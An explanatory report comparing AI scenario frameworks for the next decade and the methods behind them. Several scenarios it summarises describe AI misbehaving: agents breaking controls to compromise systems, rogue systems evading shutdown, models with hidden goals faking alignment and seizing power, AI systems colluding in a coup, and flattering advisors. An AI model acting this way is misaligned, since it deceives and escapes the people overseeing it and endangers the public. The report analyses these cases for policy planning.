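# Competing scenarios for the next decade of AI and the indicators that distinguish them

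## What an AI scenario is and what the scenarios disagree about

AI scenarios are written accounts of how artificial intelligence, and the societies that use it, could develop over the coming years. Governments, international organisations, research institutes and independent forecasters publish them, often in sets, and many recent ones run to 2030 or somewhat beyond. Their outcomes differ widely. In some, AI becomes an ordinary tool under existing institutions, or many companies and countries share the lead in building it. In others, a single company or state gains control of the technology, rival governments agree to slow it down, or AI systems escape human control.

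### Scenario, forecast and plan

A scenario is a structured, internally consistent account of one way the future could unfold, with or without a probability attached. A forecast states how likely an event is, or when it will happen, in terms that can be scored later. A plan sets out what an actor intends to do or ought to do. All three can concern the same event, such as AI automating most remote work (work done entirely through a computer) by 2030.

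A forecast needs a probability and a test. For example, a forecaster might give a 30 per cent chance (an invented figure) that by the end of 2030 AI systems will complete more than half of the tasks in a fixed sample of remote jobs to a standard that employers accept. Somebody can check the result in January 2031. One result is little evidence of whether 30 per cent was the right number, so scoring a forecaster takes many such questions.

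Two scenarios can assume the same AI capability but differ on how it affects work. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, contains two futures in which AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, many new jobs appear and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, firms push people out of most tasks and large numbers of office workers lose their jobs. The Office attached no likelihood to either future.

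A plan starts from what somebody wants. For example, a labour ministry might decide to fund retraining from 2028 in towns that depend on call centres and back offices. The ministry would test that plan by checking whether it helps, at an affordable cost, in both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios.

The two British futures differ on whether AI will complement workers or replace them. The Government Office for Science lists this as one of six critical uncertainties, meaning factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose course nobody knows. The others are capability, the distribution of frontier development and access, security, adoption and global cooperation. Scenario writers vary such factors to produce contrasting futures.

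Real forecasts are often harder to score than the invented one. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group, a small team of forecasters, defines that milestone as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Although the date is precise, companies are unlikely ever to face that choice in public, so whoever scores the forecast will have to use judgement.

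### Three kinds of scenario

Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sorted scenarios by the question their users want answered. Exploratory scenarios address what can happen. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, so they describe what their authors think most likely. Normative scenarios start from a goal and describe how to reach it. The word "scenario" has never had a settled meaning. Börjeson and colleagues acknowledge that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who developed some of the early scenarios, would not have applied the term to predictive studies.

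Most current sets of AI scenarios are exploratory. Besides the British set, they include *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, explores scenarios for geopolitics. The best-known predictive scenario is *AI 2027* (2025) by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, who called it their best guess and said their goal was predictive accuracy. Several of them then wrote a normative scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026.

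A criticism that is fair to one kind of scenario may not apply to another. Being unlikely is a serious fault in *AI 2027* but matters little for the British set, which was meant to stretch policymakers' assumptions and left out any intervention by the UK government so that officials could test policies against the result. An exploratory set can be criticised on other grounds, such as including a future that contradicts itself or omitting one worth preparing for. The Centre for Future Generations is open to the criticism about omission because it dropped futures in which powerful, freely downloadable models circulate without large-scale misuse. It dropped them because misuse matters more to policymakers and did not judge them unlikely, so the share of disasters in its set is not an estimate of their probability.

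*AI 2040* is part recommendation and part prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and AI far beyond human ability arrives in 2040 instead of about 2030. Its authors do not expect governments to do this, so the objection that governments won't is only partly relevant. However, they call the plan plausible enough to aim for, and the AI Futures Project presents its account of what would follow adoption as a prediction. Both claims can be doubted. A reader commenting beneath the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that the plan needs political leaders to adopt the AI safety community's view of the world by 2028, and that a government so alarmed might simply take over the AI companies. This objection is relevant because it concerns whether anyone could carry out the plan.

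Readers can mistake the year in a predictive scenario for the forecasters' median. A scenario needs specific dates, and Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because, when they published, they considered it the single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it even odds of arriving, were somewhat later because their forecasts had a long tail of later dates. Several newspapers afterwards compared the old most likely year with the new medians and reported a delay. In their January 2026 correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the forecasters object to this comparison, which exaggerates how much their forecasts had changed.

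One document can also contain more than one kind of scenario. *AI 2027* has two endings. The second, written after the first was finished, was meant to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

### Terms the scenarios share

The frontier means the most capable AI systems and the organisations that build them. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned. The developer cannot recall the model after release. Diffusion is the spread of an existing capability through firms, public bodies and daily life.

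Artificial general intelligence (AGI) broadly means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, but definitions vary. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the general definition as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions, some based on task performance and others on effects such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

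A forecast date for "AGI" means little without a definition, because the date depends heavily on which definition is used. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of this 69-year gap exists because automating labour also requires employers to put the machines to work, but the wording of survey questions affects answers too.

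Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it, and the word also refers to how fast this happens. The speed depends heavily on AI R&D automation, the degree to which AI systems do AI research and engineering themselves, because such systems could speed up their own improvement. The Centre for Future Generations calls a takeoff discontinuous if a leading developer goes from half-automated research to superintelligence in less than a month.

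### The starting point in December 2026

In December 2026 the leading AI systems work as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and they often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. According to the Government Office for Science, the length of software task that frontier models complete about half the time rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Abilities remain uneven across kinds of work. American companies lead at the frontier, while China leads in open-weight models. Control over agents is imperfect. *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026), written for business leaders, reports that in the preceding six months AI agents broke through their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

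### Four questions that divide the scenarios

From that starting point, the scenarios differ on how fast AI capability grows, how fast it spreads, who controls it, and whether rivals cooperate.

Hobbs and colleagues consider four possibilities for AI capability by 2030: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If it slows, AI handles well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. If it continues, AI performs many professional tasks in digital settings that might take a person a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses humans at cognitive work in general. The Government Office for Science does not include a scenario in which progress stalls. Even its lowest capability score describes systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026. The two sets of scenarios therefore differ more in their lowest level of capability than in their highest. Part of the difference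 is due to timing, because Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and the most capable systems have since passed the level at which their slowest scenario stops.

The speed of diffusion is separate from capability, although public debate often conflates them. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three points: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Long gaps have a precedent in American manufacturing, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after firms began adopting electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but that figure is not directly comparable because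 it counts people trying a product. People can sign up for a chatbot without their firms reorganising or becoming more productive.

The British scenarios span this range. Adoption proceeds at about the pace of electrification in the slowest, at the pace of the internet or smartphones in the middle ones, and faster than any precedent in the other two. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely adopted. It acknowledges that legal, organisational or cultural barriers could prevent this, but none of its five scenarios combines very capable AI with little use.

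Control is harder to define, because "AI" covers both the newest systems and the cheap ones behind them. Control is concentrated when one actor or a very small group decides how to use advanced AI and others cannot check it. The Centre for Future Generations counts a developer as a clear front-runner if it is at least a year ahead of its competitors, whether it is a company, a government effort or an international consortium. It considers powerful open-weight models to exist once the public can download at least one model whose training took more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations. The spread of such models limits how decisive any one actor's lead can become. The Government Office for Science expects the market at the frontier to stay highly concentrated while many capabilities behind it become commodities, which would widen access to AI but leave control of the best systems with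 a few actors.

The scenarios also mean different things by cooperation. At the top of the British scale, nations agree on shared standards for governing AI while strategic competition and military use continue. The Centre for Future Generations requires a binding framework among at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, that restricts the development of AI models above a certain threshold. The deal in *AI 2040* goes further and opens all AI research to view. A modest agreement on technical standards would count as success on the British scale but would not meet the other two conditions.

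The answers to these questions constrain one another. The Government Office for Science reasons that weak cooperation encourages racing and neglect of security, and the Centre for Future Generations ruled out an arms race between the United States and China in any future where AI cannot automate AI research. Whether AI systems stay under human control is a further uncertainty. The Government Office for Science scores it separately, under security, and gives the lowest score to the future where progress takes off and rivals race.

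### The main frameworks

The table below records whether each framework supplies probabilities and indicators. An indicator is an observable measure or event that is more likely under some scenarios than under others. Several frameworks contain scores or thresholds that could serve as indicators, even where they were designed for another purpose.

The three largest exploratory exercises give no probabilities. The Government Office for Science argues that calculation cannot resolve uncertainty this deep. Sarma and colleagues see more value in forecasts, since trends in computing power and investment help predict what will happen, but they too want governments to plan as defence ministries do, for contingencies whose odds are disputed. Without probabilities, a department that can take only one precaution against five possible futures must decide for itself how much weight to give each.

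| Framework | Date | End year | Scenarios | Kind | Probabilities and indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027* | April 2025 | About 2030 | One story, two endings | Predictive | Separate forecasts of dates; concrete events that readers can check |
| Özcan and colleagues, Centre for Future Generations | July 2025 | Projections to 2032 | 5, with alternative endings | Exploratory | No probabilities; thresholds for nine factors and two measures projected by year |
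| Pavel and colleagues, RAND | July 2025 | Open; the premise is that AGI emerges | 8 | Exploratory | Illustrations conditional on AGI |
| Hobbs and colleagues, OECD | February 2026 | 2030 | 4, with eight variants | Exploratory | No probabilities; capability scores from 1 to 5 |
| Government Office for Science, United Kingdom | June 2026 | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | 5 | Exploratory | No probabilities; scores from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties |
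| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | July 2026 | 2040 | One plan, compared with four others | Normative, with predicted effects | A recommendation, with a supplementary takeoff forecast |
| Snyder, Wharton School | November 2026 | 2030 | 4 | Exploratory | Recent events as signals |

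## How a set of scenarios is built

The methods used to build AI scenarios come from American military research in the 1950s and the oil industry around 1970. They differ in their inputs, their outputs, and how much of the planners' judgement a reader can see.

### From nuclear war to oil

Herman Kahn, who began his career at RAND as a physicist and mathematician (Futuribles, *KAHN Herman*), wrote early scenarios about nuclear war. Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (2014) recounts how Kahn showed the US Air Force alternative paths to a war with the Soviet Union and convinced it that different sequences of events could end very differently. He attached no probabilities to the sequences because he regarded them as strictly hypothetical. Kahn's *The Use of Scenarios* (1967) describes how an analyst follows events to branching points, where a critical choice affects what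 happens next, and then explores the branches. This forces the analyst to deal with details that people can skip in an abstract discussion.

Critics objected that scenarios could be so unrealistic that they mislead. Kahn replied that this would be the fault of the particular scenario, not the method, and that even unrealistic scenarios can help a discussion. This is a fair defence of scenarios as a way to stretch the imagination. But it also means that no bad scenario could count against the method, so showing that scenario planning works requires other evidence.

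Pierre Wack, an economist at Shell's French subsidiary, knew Kahn's approach and wanted to try it in corporate planning. He and Edward Newland went on to define scenario planning at Shell, and each led the team at some point during a decade of oil crises, according to Harvard Business Review (2013). In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so their forecasts fail at major shifts, when a company most needs them.

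### The two-axis matrix

The simplest way to build a set of scenarios is to combine two uncertainties. Planners choose a decision and a date, list the forces that could affect the decision, and rate each force for impact and uncertainty. They keep two forces that rate highly on both and describe two contrasting outcomes for each. They then draw the forces as two crossing axes, with the contrasting outcomes at opposite ends, and write a story for each of the four quadrants.

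Wack's first attempt had this form. One uncertainty was whether natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil in France, would be plentiful or scarce. The other was whether the French government would keep rules that favoured national oil companies or liberalise them to conform to European policy. The four resulting scenarios disappointed Wack, who found that combining obvious uncertainties produced only obvious, conflicting strategies. Shell's first company-wide set, which had four scenarios but was not a simple matrix, was also disappointing. Its scenarios were internally consistent and covered a wide range, but top managers could not base any decision on them.

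Much of the judgement in a scenario matrix goes into the ratings, which authors seldom explain. In *Exploring the Societal and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, Costa and Aparicio (2025) used software to sort academic papers into six topics, then rated each topic's impact and uncertainty as high or medium. They rated digital education, renewable energy and financial technology high on both. They rated molecular medicine and healthcare only medium for uncertainty, and they give no scoring rule that would explain the difference. Their four scenarios vary only the three topics rated high on both, so they have no axis for who controls AI or whether it stays under control. Another team could have chosen different topics from the same papers and produced an equally neat matrix.

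A matrix is also misleading when its axes depend on each other. Suppose planners cross AI capability with international cooperation and consider high and low equally likely on each axis. If the two are independent, each corner has a probability of 25 per cent. The Government Office for Science, however, expects higher capability to encourage an arms race and so reduce cooperation. If the chance of high cooperation is 20 per cent when capability is high and 80 per cent when it is low (invented figures), the corners where both are high or both are low have a probability of 10 per cent each, and the other two have 40 per cent each. The matrix looks the same whether or not the axes are independent. If the dependence were complete, two of the four corners would be impossible and the planners would in effect have one axis.

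Wack came to think that these dependences were the most useful thing to study. Futurescreening (2015), summarising research by Chermack and Coons on his private papers, reports his view that no variable in the real world moves alone. He looked for what he called predetermined elements, events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet played out. For example, after heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows the river can say roughly which day the flood will reach each city downstream.

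He applied the idea to oil producers. On Shell's projections, Iran would find more oil than it pumped for about five years, and then its reserves would start to fall. Wack and his colleagues concluded that Iran would then stop expanding production and try to raise prices. The analysis ruled out futures that had looked possible, such as one where Gulf producers went on meeting all the world's extra demand. The conclusion still relied on a judgement that Iran's government would act in its long-term interest, but managers could see that assumption and argue with it.

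### Morphological analysis and the first British set

General morphological analysis extends the matrix to more than two uncertainties. Planners list several possible outcomes for each uncertainty and compare the outcomes two at a time. If two outcomes cannot plausibly occur together, the planners discard every combination that contains both. This leaves a list of combinations with no known contradictions, but someone still has to choose the scenarios from that list.

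*AI 2030 Scenarios* (Government Office for Science, 2025) describes how the British government built its first set of AI scenarios. In 2023, the team started with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five broader ones: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. It defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Consistency tests reduced these to 13. A vote by experts then helped to select five scenarios that seemed sufficiently diverse and interesting. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government took part in workshops or peer review.

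Rejecting a few pairs of outcomes can eliminate most of the combinations. One pair, such as low capability with high use, specifies two of the five uncertainties and leaves three free, so rejecting it removes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 32 combinations. Four rejected pairs are enough to cut 32 to 13 if they link the five uncertainties in a chain. The Office's account of its method gives the number of combinations that remained but not the rejected pairs, so readers cannot tell whether the excluded combinations were impossible or merely seemed odd in 2023.

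The table gives the published scores, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| 2023 scenario | What happens | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Capable but unpredictable open-source models cause harm through misuse and accidents | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Technology firms' narrow systems automate jobs and provoke a backlash | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
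| AI "Wild West" | Many actors run moderately capable systems, and malicious tools multiply | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A very general system spreads quickly, and nobody can evaluate it fully | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slower than expected and investors lose interest | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Three of the five scenarios contain a score of 3, which is neither of the extremes the team tested. The Government Office for Science calls its two-outcome axes unrealistically binary and says it added complexity back after the selection. The finished scenarios therefore differ slightly from the combinations that passed the consistency tests.

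The tests also missed anything that was not on the list of uncertainties. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, automation unsettles the labour market even though use of AI is only moderate. When the Government Office for Science revised this scenario in 2026, it raised the adoption score from 3 to 5, reasoning that widespread job displacement requires many firms to adopt AI. In 2023 job losses were only one part of the uncertainty about use, so comparing outcomes could not have exposed the problem.

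The choice of extremes was also a judgement, and one of them soon became outdated. The low end of capability, as set in 2023, described systems limited to answering requests under human oversight, but by mid-2026 AI agents were carrying out long tasks on their own.

### The 2026 scenarios

For the June 2026 update, the Government Office for Science made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty and scored all six from 1 to 5. This allows 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 combinations, of which the Office wrote up five. Most of the others differ from a neighbour by a single point, so the set is less sparse than the count implies. The selection is harder to follow than in 2023 because the Office reports no new shortlist or vote, though it says that it used the same methodology and held expert workshops and peer review.

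The Office's glossary calls for axes that are independent of each other, but an annex describes at length how the six axes affect one another. More capable AI tends to narrow access, weaken security and displace more workers, while better security encourages adoption. Full independence would make morphological analysis pointless, since a consistency test can reject a combination only where one uncertainty constrains another. Users need a record of these dependences, and the annex provides one. But many of the effects it lists could go in either direction, so whoever writes the scenario has to decide which one prevails. For example, highly capable AI could drive an arms race that divides countries further, or it could push them to cooperate.

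In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because computing power, suitable data and the current design of AI systems all reach limits. A market correction that year bankrupts many start-ups. Public opposition and legal liability hold back adoption. Most job losses fall on junior staff, and China narrows the American lead.

Open Frontier has the same level of capability, but distributed differently. Open-weight models come close to the best proprietary ones, and Chinese systems become the default outside the United States and Europe. Businesses gain cheap AI that they can adapt, but so do criminals and hostile states. Rogue systems occasionally evade shutdown and accumulate resources.

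In the Augmented Growth scenario, AI can do most remote work, but law, social preference and shortages of computing power keep people involved. Dangerous incidents have led to better technical safety and shared standards among allies, although compliance is partial. Unemployment stays stable and real wages rise.

Transformation Economy assumes equal capability but far less cooperation. Two American companies hold nearly the whole market. Firms suddenly begin automating remote work in 2029, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. British unemployment reaches recession levels, and much of the profit goes abroad.

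In Take-Off, automated AI research produces systems that, from 2029, outperform experts at almost all cognitive tasks. A partnership between the US government and leading companies controls the best systems. China is close behind and has nationalised its AI industry. Under the pressure of the race, officials dismiss warnings about the leading system, which acquired hidden goals during training and now runs critical infrastructure.

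| 2026 scenario | Capability | Distribution and model access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the headings of the scenario texts. For Slow Burn, the heading gives 3 for access, but the annex that compares the two editions gives 2. The scores are also not measurements on a fixed scale. A 1 for adoption still means that people use AI widely, and a 5 for security still allows some malicious use.

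Grouping many small uncertainties under one score can hide differences between them. The "distribution and model access" score covers both how many developers compete at the frontier and how easily the public can afford their products. According to the Government Office for Science, the bottom of that scale combines a near-monopoly with high costs that limit public access. The Transformation Economy scenario gets the lowest score, even though AI in it is affordable for most applications. A competition regulator would want to separate the number of suppliers from the price, but can't do so from this score.

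### What the British rules leave out

The exercise excludes probabilities, new UK government policies, and any claim that only one of the five futures can happen, though each exclusion has a drawback.

When a set of scenarios has no probabilities, its users supply their own weights. The Department of Health and Social Care treated high AI capability as a baseline when it adapted the set, and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. According to the case study in the Government Office for Science report, the question for health policy is how Britain uses advanced AI, not whether it will exist. This may be sensible, but in effect the department gave no weight to a slowdown. A hospital system that invested heavily on that basis would not have tested its plans against the possibility that the technology falls short.

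The exclusion of British policy is artificial, because every scenario must assume that the government does nothing before 2030, which the Government Office for Science conceded in the first edition is implausible. The exclusion is also hard to maintain. In Augmented Growth, the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, agree on international safety standards, which Britain could hardly do without a policy.

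The scenarios can overlap, and one can turn into another, so nobody will be able to say in 2030 that Open Frontier has come true and the other four have not. This suits a set built for testing policies, but it makes the set harder to use for tracking events, because a single development, such as a cheap and capable Chinese model, could fit several scenarios at once.

Choosing how hopeful or bleak to make the scenarios also takes judgement. In 2023 the Office left out benign futures because most of the experts it consulted thought good outcomes would need government action. Members of the public who discussed that set preferred AI Disappoints, the only scenario without the risks that frightened them in the others. In 2026 the Office added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities.

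### Assumption-based planning

Assumption-based planning, which researchers at RAND developed for the US Army around 1990, starts from an existing plan instead of from the outside world. Planners list everything that must hold for the plan to succeed. They then pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing (the plan fails without them) and vulnerable (they could break within the plan's lifetime). For each of these, they choose an indicator that would show the assumption weakening, and they prepare some actions to help keep it true and others to limit the damage if it breaks.

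The British scenarios offer material for such a list, although the Government Office for Science did not build them this way. It sets out what would have to be true in its futures with high adoption and displacement. Investment in computing power must accelerate worldwide, and using AI for a job must become much cheaper than employing a person. Public backlash must not stop firms from automating, and the UK must keep its access to foreign models.

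The last condition would matter, for example, to a health service that planned to run its appointments on an American model. The assumption of continued access is load-bearing, because the plan fails if access ends. It is also vulnerable, because in Take-Off even close allies receive the leading systems months late. A suitable indicator would be the delay between a model's release to American customers and its release to British ones. If the delay grew beyond three months, the health service could switch to an open-weight model it had already tested. The three-month threshold is invented, and choosing one is a judgement, though the finished plan would show only the number.

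The output is a short watch list with a response for each item, which an official can use more directly than a 2,000-word story. The weakness is that people rarely write down assumptions they have never thought to question. The Office's guidance on shocks helps by having users consider policies they expect to work, trends they expect to continue and events they do not expect, and then suppose the opposite. One example is the belief that big technology companies will quickly catch up with anyone who overtakes them.

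### The Delphi method

The Delphi method, which RAND researchers devised in the 1950s, gathers expert judgement while limiting the influence of rank and personality. A coordinator sends the same questions to a panel of experts, who answer separately and anonymously. The coordinator then returns a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts may revise their views. After a few rounds, the coordinator reports a typical answer, the spread around it and the arguments of those who still disagree.

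A Delphi panel can supply several inputs that other methods need, such as the list of uncertainties, the extremes of an axis or a probability. The British team instead consulted experts through workshops, a vote and peer review, and reported no anonymous rounds of revision in its published method. Workshop participants can question one another's reasoning directly, but a confident speaker can also sway the group.

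In a Delphi exercise, the choice of panel, the wording of the questions and the coordinator's summaries all involve hidden judgement. Agreement after several rounds may mean that members learned from each other's arguments, or only that those with unusual views gave way to the majority. Costa and Aparicio cite a study that combined a Delphi process with a probability model and found a high chance that AI would push unemployment to between 40 and 50 per cent by 2040. The model can only work out what the panel's opinions imply, so it cannot correct them if most members already expect rapid automation.

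### Writing one storyline

An author can also skip the combinations and write a single story period by period. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al.) uses this method. The author describes the present, decides what is most likely to happen in the next few months, treats that as settled and moves on to the next period. These decisions are based on a set of trends and the author's beliefs about how companies, governments and AI systems respond to events. The result is one dated chain of causes and effects.

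This procedure handles dependence better than a matrix does, because each step takes account of everything before it. If a theft of model weights in one chapter makes governments suspicious, the next chapter can show the effect on negotiations. However, the author explores only one path. If a story has ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given the steps before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 per cent, although no single step would seem doubtful to a reader. Each step is also a branching point in Kahn's sense, and the published story seldom records the alternatives or how close the decision was.

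Writers of normative scenarios choose an end state and work backwards from it. *Choosing a Perspective on the Future*, from the Hudson Institute, says the end state can be as unlikely as world government. The British guidance calls this technique backcasting and recommends it for planning a route to a preferred future. The finished story reads much the same whichever way it was written, but one written forwards shows where its writer thinks events are heading, while one written backwards shows only that a route to the end state exists.

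The British set also needed narratives, because scores do not show what causes an outcome. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but the slowdown in Slow Burn comes from technical limits and a lack of good data, while in Open Frontier it comes from a geopolitical conflict that disrupts chip supply. A government would follow the results of new training runs to watch for the first, and shipping and export controls in East Asia to watch for the second.

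## Scenarios sorted by how many actors control advanced AI

The British set treats control of frontier AI as one of six uncertainties, while three other sets are organised around it. They sort futures by whether one actor or several build the most capable AI, or by how far governments take charge of the work. Governments can directly influence who controls frontier AI. For example, export controls on advanced chips affect how many countries can train a frontier model.

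### Three ways of sorting

At RAND, Pavel and colleagues drafted scenarios from the existing literature, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them into eight. They looked for the futures with the largest effects, whether or not these were likely. Interviewees regularly said centralisation was important to how AGI would affect world politics, but disliked describing the result as the United States winning or losing. The final grid therefore pairs each of four outcomes with two ways of developing AGI.

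| | AGI empowers the United States | AGI empowers US adversaries | AGI weakens both | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) built the five scenarios in *The future of AI* from nine yes-or-no factors, but presents them along two axes, fast or gradual progress and centralised or decentralised development. Progress is fast if AI-automated research leads to fully autonomous, general-purpose agents, and gradual if it levels off into narrower systems. Development is centralised if a single actor dominates. Each scenario has two endings, and the same fictional companies recur across the set: FrontierAI, the American leader;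 OmniAI, an American developer of open-weight models; and UnboundAI, a Chinese rival.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, sort futures by government strategy instead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and think that building superintelligence soon would, by default, lead to humans losing control. Their four scenarios are Light-Touch, US National Project, Threat of Sabotage, and Off Switch and Halt. They favour the last and call the other three reckless. One scenario can lead to another, and real events could mix them.

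### Several developers at the frontier

In RAND's "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" scenario, companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI. The United States gains most because its firms and agencies adopt AGI quickly and its allies help keep advanced chips from China and Russia. The allies must stay united because the United States does not control the chip supply chain alone. AGI must also earn enough to keep private investors interested, and its developers must make it reliable.

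In the Cold War 2 scenario, AGI stays so expensive that only large firms and states can build it. The United States and China end up roughly level, and both use AGI in drones, submarines and cyber weapons. Pavel and colleagues class this as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States loses its clear lead.

The Wild Frontier scenario makes the opposite assumption about cost. Chips become widely available, powerful models leak or their developers release them, and many states, companies and criminals run AGI for their own purposes. Some of them ignore safety. Governments then face several kinds of disruption at once and have fewer advantages over everyone else.

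CFG's Plateau also has many developers, but much weaker AI. Good training data runs out and investment dries up. In 2027 FrontierAI bets on a training run with five times the computing power used for any public model. In one ending, "A bright winter", the run disappoints and AI companies' shares crash, but cheap AI keeps spreading and people have time to adapt. In the worse ending, "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds, and OmniAI matches the new system within months and publishes the weights. Outsiders then remove the safeguards, and ransomware attacks hit shops, logistics networks and local governments.

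In *Take-off*, FrontierAI and UnboundAI almost fully automate their research by 2028, and by 2030 AI systems run entire organisations while people approve their recommendations. The endings differ in whether those systems share human goals. In *The cognitive revolution*, they broadly promote human welfare, though some acquire aims of their own and people no longer feel in control. In *Loss of control*, most of them have only been pretending to share human goals. They seize power in early 2032 and build a joint successor to pursue a compromise between their conflicting goals. Until the takeover, an outside observer would have little evidence of which ending was coming, because most safety researchers believe alignment is solved.

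In the Light-Touch scenario, which is closest to the present, companies lead and governments intervene little. Barnett and Scher don't expect this to last, because they think foreign states will steal the most advanced models or governments will step in once private AI can help design new weapons.

These futures depend heavily on whether defence can keep pace with attack. Defence keeps pace in RAND's coalition scenario, where widespread AGI helps people resist cyberattacks cheaply. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because some threats, such as biological weapons, seem easier to make than to defend against. The balance may differ by threat, since a software company can patch its product in a day but a health service cannot vaccinate a country that fast.

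### One company or country in front

In RAND's "New '90s" scenario, AI is much better at finding security holes than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of AI development. Foreign developers trail by more than a year in building AGI and by several years in applying it. For this to happen, export controls and security against theft must work, the United States must depend little on other countries, and AGI must not undermine the state that controls it.

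The Authoritarian Advantage scenario assumes that AGI fixes old weaknesses of dictatorship. Surveillance would identify dissidents accurately, robots would replace low-skilled workers, and a loyal AI system would give the ruler facts that officials would hide. Pavel and colleagues add that privacy law and public consultation could slow adoption in democracies. However, an AI system trained to please its owner could flatter a dictator as readily as an official would, so the assumption that its advice would be honest needs separate evidence.

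The AGI Coup scenario drops the assumption that people can control AGI. A few companies race, their safeguards fail, and AI systems cooperate to take power from governments and developers. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that such a takeover would require collusion on a far larger scale than research has shown, and they do not try to explain how it would happen.

A US National Project would aim for something like the New '90s on purpose. The government would merge the country's leading AI projects or back one of them, build superintelligence before China, and use it to stop competing projects abroad. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about half a per cent of American GDP in their peak years. Barnett and Scher list seven ways such a project could fail:

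- The United States loses its lead.
- Dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or hostile states.
- The race causes a war.
- Hardware or software reaches its limits.
- The AI escapes control.
- Superintelligence brings no decisive advantage.
- Someone uses the project to seize power, or politics prevents its use.

In CFG's Big AI, the same five American firms lead in both endings, selling agents that most offices come to depend on. The US government restricts open-weight models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The endings differ in how far the restrictions reach and whether Europe has an alternative. In The agent economy, the United States bans the open release of such models, but a European company builds a competitive one and four of the five American firms stay in the European market. In Silicon blackmail, the rule also stops cloud providers abroad from hosting the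 training runs. European customers have no alternative, so the American firms can threaten to leave unless the EU relaxes its regulations.

### Rivals who hold each other back

In the Corked Bottle scenario, an accident, such as an AI malfunction that damages critical infrastructure, leads to a treaty restricting AGI. The United States and China both continue developing it in secret, but more slowly. This scenario requires the accident to happen early and AGI to remain hard enough to build that only a few actors need restraining.

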